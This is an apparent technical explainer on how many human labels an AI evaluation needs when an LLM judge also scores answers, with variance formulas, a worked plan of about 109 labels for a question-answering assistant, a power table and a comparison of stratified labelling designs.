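Asking several judges to score each item multiplies k. In the Arena experiment with three judges and five wordings of the instructions, averaging raised the estimated gain from about 1.15 to 1.18. If the average needed 15 calls, each at a thousandth of a label's price, the total saving would fall from 11% with a single call to 6%, so the single call would be the better choice.

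These formulas leave out the fixed costs of setting up a judge. Somebody has to write the judge's instructions and test them on separate labels. Suppose that takes 50 labels, and the judge costs nothing to run and has a ρ² of 0.4. On an evaluation that needs 100 labels, it would save only 40, fewer than the set-up used. On an evaluation that needs 1,000, it would save 400, or 350 after set-up. A team that reuses the judge can spread the set-up over many evaluations.

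Chen and colleagues describe two earlier methods that include costs. Angelopoulos and colleagues used pilot data to decide how to divide a budget when they introduced tuned PPI. Broska and colleagues (2025) chose the numbers of human labels and model predictions together, within a cost limit. They started from the same variance formula, so for a simple average their optimum should agree with the one above. Chen and colleagues instead treat the pool as fixed, because in many studies the number of patients or cells is already settled and only the number to label is left to choose.

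### Planning one evaluation

Suppose people accepted 60% of the answers from an old version of the question-answering assistant, a figure the team knows from a large earlier study. The team hopes that the new version reaches 70% and wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size with a two-sided 5% test. The number of human labels needed without a judge is

n₀ = Var(Y) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference)² = 0.21 × 7.85 / 0.01 = 165

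The team has 2,000 answers from the new version, and a pilot with 50 labels gave a correlation of 0.6. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides an equation for the number of human reviews needed to match a target sample. Solved for n, it becomes

n = n₀(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n₀/M)

This gives 165 × 0.64 / 0.970, or 109 labels. Chen and colleagues count only the N unlabelled answers in the pool, which leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

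n = ½ × [n₀ − N + √((n₀ − N)² + 4N × n₀ × (1 − ρ²))]

With N = 1,891, this also gives 109, because both equations come from the same variance formula.

The pilot leaves it uncertain how many labels the team needs. The team needs 142 labels if the true correlation is 0.39, but only 75 if it is 0.75. The table shows what happens if the team collects 109 labels anyway.

| True correlation | Chance of detecting the improvement with 109 labels |
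|---|---|
| No judge | 62% |
| 0.39 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 92% |

An overoptimistic pilot therefore makes the evaluation less likely to detect the improvement, but no more likely to produce a false positive. A team that must not miss a real improvement should plan for a correlation nearer the bottom of the range. The 50 pilot labels can count towards the total if the team drew the items at random and did not use the labels to adjust the judge. The team should decide whether to collect more labels based on the correlation, not on whether the new version appears to be better.

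The best plan also depends on the judge's price. At k = 0.01, scoring all 2,000 answers costs as much as 20 human labels, which raises the total cost from 109 labels to the equivalent of 129 and cuts the saving from 34% to 22%. In the cheapest design, the judge scores only about 850 answers and people label 114, which costs the equivalent of 122 labels and saves 26%. If the judge has already scored the whole pool for another purpose, using those scores adds no cost, and the plan with 109 human labels is better.

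Kim also considers a judge that is more reliable on some kinds of item than on others. In one example, a pool of 1,000 items has two equal groups, with a ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human labels, the best plan takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, a total of 94. Labelling the same share of both groups would take 102. Kim compares the best plan with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of its labels in the group where the judge is already reliable. Across the other cases Kim examined, unequal shares reduced the number of labels by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the two values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3. With a pilot of 50 labels split between two groups, a team could rarely measure the difference in the judge's reliability well enough to benefit from unequal shares.
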